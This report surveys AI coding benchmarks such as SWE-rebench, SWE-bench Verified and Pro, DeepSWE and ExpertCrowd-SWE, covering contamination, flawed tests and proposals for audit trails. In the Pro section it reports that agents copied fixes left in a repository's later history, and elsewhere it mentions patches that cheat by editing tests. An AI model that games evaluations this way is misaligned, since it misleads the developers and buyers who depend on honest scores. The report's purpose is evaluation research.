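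In December, Flash beat the larger Gemini 3 Pro on SWE-rebench by 1.1 points, or about half an issue. Flash also narrowly led in the SWE-bench team's run on Verified, but Vals AI's run had Pro ahead. The agreement between the two benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that Flash is really ahead of Pro.

DeepSeek V3.2 probably moved up partly because of the scaffold. Its score rose from 48.5% in December to 60.9% in February, when it averaged about 84 steps per issue, more than the old limit allowed.

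#### MiniMax and Verified

MiniMax M2.5 is harder to explain away. By their developers' own figures on SWE-bench Verified, it scored 80.2% and Opus 4.6 scored 80.8%. On SWE-rebench it was 12.1 points behind in January and 10.7 points behind in February. The two sets shouldn't overlap, because the February window runs from 1 February to 1 March. (AI Productivity seems to have read its starting date, 01/02/2026, as 2 January.)

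MiniMax's other models show the same pattern. The table gives their lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 in percentage points, with negative numbers where they were behind.

| Model | Verified (Vals AI) | SWE-rebench |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.1 | +4.8 | −20.2 (December) |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +4.2 | −7.5 (January), −5.4 (February) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | +3.8 | −8.1 (February) |

Any one of these reversals could be chance, but chance is less likely to produce the same direction for three models across three months. The scaffold explains part of the pattern, because Sonnet 4.5 does unusually badly in mini-SWE-agent. In Wizwand's scores for Verified, Sonnet 4.5 beats M2.1 by 1.2 points in SWE-agent and by 3.6 in OpenHands, which is still far from 20 points.

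Verified therefore seems to favour the MiniMax models. They may have memorised the fixes, or they may have been trained heavily on similar issues from the same 12 projects. Resolved rates can't distinguish these explanations. Testing the models on new issues from those projects would help, since only the training on similar issues would improve their results there.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 may be another case. Vals AI scored it at 88.6% on Verified, compared with 82.0% for Opus 4.7, and put it six points ahead of GPT-5.5. TheWinCentral, a technology news site, reports that the two Opus models scored almost the same on SWE-rebench at high reasoning effort, and that GPT-5.5 at medium effort resolved more issues than Opus 4.8.

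Contamination would produce a gain on old issues with no gain on new ones. But the reasoning settings may differ, and they affect scores. GPT-5.5 scored 58.9% on SWE-rebench at medium effort and 62.7% at the highest. If the runs used the spring batch of 110 issues, the sample was also too small to reliably detect a real improvement of several points.

### Where the leaderboards stand

In early May 2026, the latest full table on SWE-rebench's page showed the February results. Claude Opus 4.6 led with an average score of 65.3%, followed by GPT-5.2 at 64.4%, while GLM-5, GPT-5.4 and the commercial agent Junie tied at 62.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro came seventh by average score but first by pass@5, resolving 43 of the 57 issues at least once. SWE-rebench has since released the spring batch and the July edition in five languages, whose scores aren't comparable with February's.

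SWE-bench-Live's site is less useful for comparing recent models. In March 2026 its leaderboard still covered issues from January 2024 to April 2025, and the latest news item was from June 2025. All of those issues are older than every model in the eight-model table at the start of this section.

The SWE-bench team still listed Verified on its site in November 2026, with the mini-SWE-agent results as the default view. Developers' use of it has been changing since February, when OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* announced that the company had stopped reporting the score and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. OpenAI reported a Pro score for GPT-5.5. Other developers continued to report Verified scores for a while, including Anthropic, with 87.6% for Claude Opus 4.7 in April alongside results on Pro and the multilingual set, and Alibaba, with 80.4% for Qwen 3.7 Max in May.

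Independent testers have also moved away from Verified. The Center for AI Safety now tracks Pro on its dashboard, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Vals AI no longer runs Verified on new models because the scores are so close to 100%. The coding index in Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* combines FrontierCode, which has 132 software engineering tasks, with Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, and technical questions from SWE Atlas. It doesn't include Verified, SWE-bench-Live or SWE-rebench.

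## Held-out, private and newly written tasks as alternatives

Live benchmarks use recent issues to keep answers out of a model's training data. Other benchmarks keep the answers secret or use tasks that nobody has solved in public. SWE-Bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI released in September 2025, relied partly on secrecy and partly on copyright law to keep its answers out of training data.

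### What SWE-Bench Pro hides

SWE-Bench Pro has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. Scale AI published 731 of them, from 11 open-source projects. It holds back another 858, from 12 other open-source projects, to check later whether agents have overfitted to the public ones. The remaining 276 come from 18 private codebases that Scale AI bought from start-ups. It reports scores on these commercial tasks but doesn't release the tasks themselves.

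All the open-source projects in SWE-Bench Pro have copyleft licences such as the GPL, which let anyone use and change the code but require modified versions to be distributed under the same terms. The benchmark's paper argues that this makes companies unlikely to train commercial models on the code, but it doesn't test that claim. The licences can't have worked completely, because OpenAI later found that some models could produce details of the public tasks.

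Scale AI hasn't published its list of held-out tasks, but the tasks come from public projects, so the original code changes are online. A lower score on the held-out set than on the public one would suggest that developers had tuned their agents to the public tasks or trained on the benchmark files. It wouldn't show that a model had memorized the original changes, because the model could have seen those for both sets. The 2025 paper gives no scores on the held-out set.

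Only the commercial set keeps the fixes themselves private. The table compares it with the public set, using runs that limited each agent to 50 turns and $2 per public task.

| Model | Public set | Commercial set | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 25.9% | 15.7% | −10.2 |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 23.3% | 14.9% | −8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | −4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | −8.5 |
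| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5% | 10.1% | −3.4 |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% | −1.3 |

The paper doesn't give a cost limit for the commercial runs, but they include models that appear only in the $2 results, so they are probably best compared with those. The choice makes a large difference, because GPT-5 resolved 25.9% of the public tasks in the $2 results and 41.8% in the paper's main results, which mention no cost limit.

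GPT-5's drop at high effort is nearly four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Opus 4.1's drop is less than two standard errors. Models' memory of public fixes may explain some of the drops, but start-ups' code also follows conventions that no model has learned, and their tasks may be harder. Researchers can compare patch sizes and test quality between Verified and SWE-bench-Live, but only Scale AI can do so for the commercial set.

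### How Pro lost its recommendation

When OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified in February 2026, it recommended the public set of SWE-bench Pro, calling Pro imperfect but less contaminated. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that frontier models' scores on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

Part of that rise comes from the test settings. The starting figure matches GPT-5's score at medium effort under the $2 limit. The best score in Scale AI's main results was 43.6%, from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rise from that score is 37 points instead of 57.

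Some agents had also been copying the fix from a project's later history, which the usual test environment left where they could find it. CAIS, the Center for AI Safety, published a version of the public set that removes this history and blocks access to GitHub, though it warned that stronger models might find other ways to cheat. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), which describes a model for scientific work, also reports changing the official environment before testing on Pro. Scores from the changed and unchanged environments aren't strictly comparable. Differences between scaffolds make comparison harder still. CAIS measured GPT-5.4-nano at 37.4% in a command-line scaffold and 52.1% in OpenAI's Codex.

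According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis removed Pro from its index of coding agents in mid-June 2026 because of the copying and replaced it with DeepSWE, a set of newly written tasks. Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 points on Pro, and the switch raised its index score from 65 to 76, ahead of Claude Code with Opus 4.8.

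In July, OpenAI published an audit of the public set. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. Investigator agents then studied each flagged task in its repository several times, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4% of the set) broken. In a parallel review, five software engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 (34.1%) broken. OpenAI put the share at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. Scale AI doesn't appear to have replied publicly.

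The audit found tests that were too narrow or too wide, as in Verified, along with misleading instructions and tests that let incomplete fixes pass. In one task from the Open Library project, the instructions asked for one space but the hidden test required two.

Scale AI had tried to prevent such mismatches by having people rewrite each task description, list the requirements that the tests check and, where necessary, give the names of new functions. Without these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%.

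The 30% estimate applies to the whole public set, unlike the 59.4% in OpenAI's audit of Verified, because the filter covered every task. It may be too low, since the closer reviews left out the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag. It may also be somewhat too high, because the engineers could read the filter's analysis after forming their own opinion, and that analysis described a possible fault in every task they saw.

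### Private benchmarks

Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) avoids public code altogether by using ten tasks on production code licensed from other companies, such as calculating taxes or getting a customer's bill right. Claude Fable 5.1 did best, resolving 38.8%. Each of the eight systems tested attempted every task eight times, for 640 attempts in total, but repeated attempts don't make up for having only ten tasks. If the agent either always or never solved each task, the standard error from the choice of tasks would be about 15 points.

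AI developers also have internal benchmarks. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 gave a score of 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4. The announcement didn't describe the tasks or how OpenAI had checked them, and gave no scores for other companies' models. Anthropic compared Claude Opus 4.7 with its own previous model on an internal coding test, and the software company Cursor promoted its Composer 2.5 model with scores on CursorBench.

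Internal tests can be useful to the company that runs them, because it can inspect the failures and knows whether the tasks resemble its own work. A customer can't tell how many tasks the 4.6-point gain for GPT-5.5 is based on, or how good those tasks are.

Testing a closed model can also leak a private benchmark, because the owner normally has to send the tasks and parts of the code to the model's developer.

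### Tasks that engineers write from scratch

An engineer can write a new task for a public project and never publish the solution there. DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve, has 113 such tasks from 91 projects. Epoch AI notes that DeepSWE's hand-written tests check what the program does instead of how the agent wrote it, which should avoid most narrow tests.

Toptal, which supplies freelance engineers, went further with ExpertCrowd-SWE in November 2026. It has 100 tasks, 24 public and 76 held out. Task writers weren't allowed to use a bug that someone had already fixed in public, or to have AI devise the task or its solution. Most tasks start from code committed in August or September 2026. The median solution changes 471 lines, compared with an average of 107 in Pro.

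Before a task is released, its author's solution must earn full marks, while the unchanged code and a patch that adds only a comment must earn zero. For 35 tasks, the authors also wrote a different correct solution that the grader had to accept. For 30 tasks, the grader had to reject patches that cheat, such as by editing the tests. SWE-bench checked its tests against only one correct solution, the gold patch.

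This takes a lot of skilled work. Thirty-nine engineers contributed, but the final 100 tasks came from only 17 of them.

Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 67.3%, but the benchmark gives partial credit, and only 26.6% of the model's attempts earned full marks. Toptal also chose the final tasks because they were difficult for current frontier models. This leaves more room for improvement, but means the scores don't measure how often agents fail at ordinary work.

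*ExpertCrowd-SWE* acknowledges that models have probably trained on the public projects its tasks use, so they may still know the code. The tasks can also stop being new if a project's own developers later make the same change, so Toptal watches the projects for overlapping work.

Outsiders can use the 24 public tasks to check how the grading works, but not to confirm the overall score precisely, because the 95% interval for Opus 5.5 would be roughly 10 points on either side. The public tasks can also enter future training data. DeepSWE is more exposed to this risk because Datacurve's public package includes the tests for its tasks.

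#### Grading without a fixed answer

Realistic tasks are harder to grade. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* contrasts a Pro task of 6,008 characters, full of function names and file paths, with a 639-character message that contains none. An agent can satisfy the short request in many more ways, so Snorkel AI has another agent write tests to suit each submitted solution, following experts' instructions. This should accept more correct solutions, but models are no longer graded on exactly the same tests. The benchmark's bug tasks also come from real pull requests, so the fixes may still appear in training data.

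Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) is a harder edition of a benchmark with grading criteria written by open-source maintainers. A solution scores zero if it fails an essential criterion; otherwise it earns weighted credit.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
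| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

SWE-2 falls from third place to last among these six models. The new reference solutions change 89% more lines on average, so the model may be worse at larger changes, or its developers may have tuned it to tasks like those in the older edition.

### An audit trail for published scores

In November 2026 Ganhotra proposed the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would accompany each published score and contain:

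- how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed
- the details that the tests require without the task stating them
- what the testers did to prevent leaks
- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if it has one

Ganhotra wants companies to do the same for internal benchmarks, arguing that buyers rely on these numbers. Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 chief information officers in which external benchmark scores had become a routine part of choosing a model. A manager who reads "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation has no way of knowing that some of the tests were unfair or that the model may have trained on the fixes.

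The second score could change how people read the first. An agent that scores 80.3% on Pro's public set resolves 587 of 731 tasks. If it resolved 150 of the 249 tasks that the engineers judged broken, it would have resolved 437 of the other 482, or 90.7%, and the first score would understate its ability. If it resolved 200 of the broken tasks, it would have scored 80.3% on both groups, which would suggest lenient tests, leaked answers or unusually good guessing. Outsiders can't calculate the second score, because OpenAI hasn't published its labels for Pro's tasks either.

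A published list of the unstated names and messages that a public benchmark's tests require can enter training data and give models what they need to pass narrow tests. Publishing only the identifiers of the broken tasks would still let others calculate the second score.

A private benchmark's owner could report the number of tasks, how the tasks were reviewed and the margin of error without revealing any task. Readers would have to trust the owner's account unless an independent auditor could see the tasks.

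### What each approach costs

| | Freshness | Task quality | Reproducibility | Cost of making it | What ends its usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-verified (SWE-bench Verified) | Fixes public for years | Three reviewers per task, but at least 16% flawed | Anyone can rerun all of it | About $100 to review a task | Memorized fixes and scores near 100% |
| Live (SWE-bench-Live, SWE-rebench) | New until models have later cutoffs | Mostly automatic checks | Good within a fixed batch, poor between batches | About $1.70 in model fees to prepare a task with RepoLaunch | Each batch ages within months, but maintainers can add another |
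| Held-out or private (Pro's commercial set, Real-SWE) | Fixes unpublished when the code is private | Outsiders can't judge | Only the owner can rerun it | Buying or licensing code, then preparing tasks | A leak, or models that solve most tasks |
| Newly written (DeepSWE, ExpertCrowd-SWE) | No public fix at release | Engineers write the tasks and the grading | Anyone can rerun the public tasks | Skilled engineers' time for every task | Published tasks enter training data, or scores bunch together |

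Rerunning a public benchmark can also require a lot of storage. The software images that CAIS built for Pro's 731 public tasks take up 2.3 terabytes. Newly written tasks also need maintenance. *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) reports that Datacurve had to fix problems caused by changes in the libraries that some tasks depend on and remove unreliable tests. The models' ranking stayed close to the original.

Keeping a benchmark's tasks secret protects it from leaks, but it can still stop distinguishing between models as they improve. By early October 2026, four models were within 0.9 points of one another on DeepSWE v1.1, at about 72%. The same four span 34.8 points on ExpertCrowd-SWE, although its partial credit and deliberately difficult tasks make the comparison inexact. Artificial Analysis' *Methodik des Coding Agent Index* describes an edition of the index that used DeepSWE, while its *Coding Agent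 Index Methodology* describes a later edition that uses a version of FrontierCode 2.0 instead. Each replacement requires people to write another set of tasks, whereas a live benchmark can use bugs that developers fix anyway.
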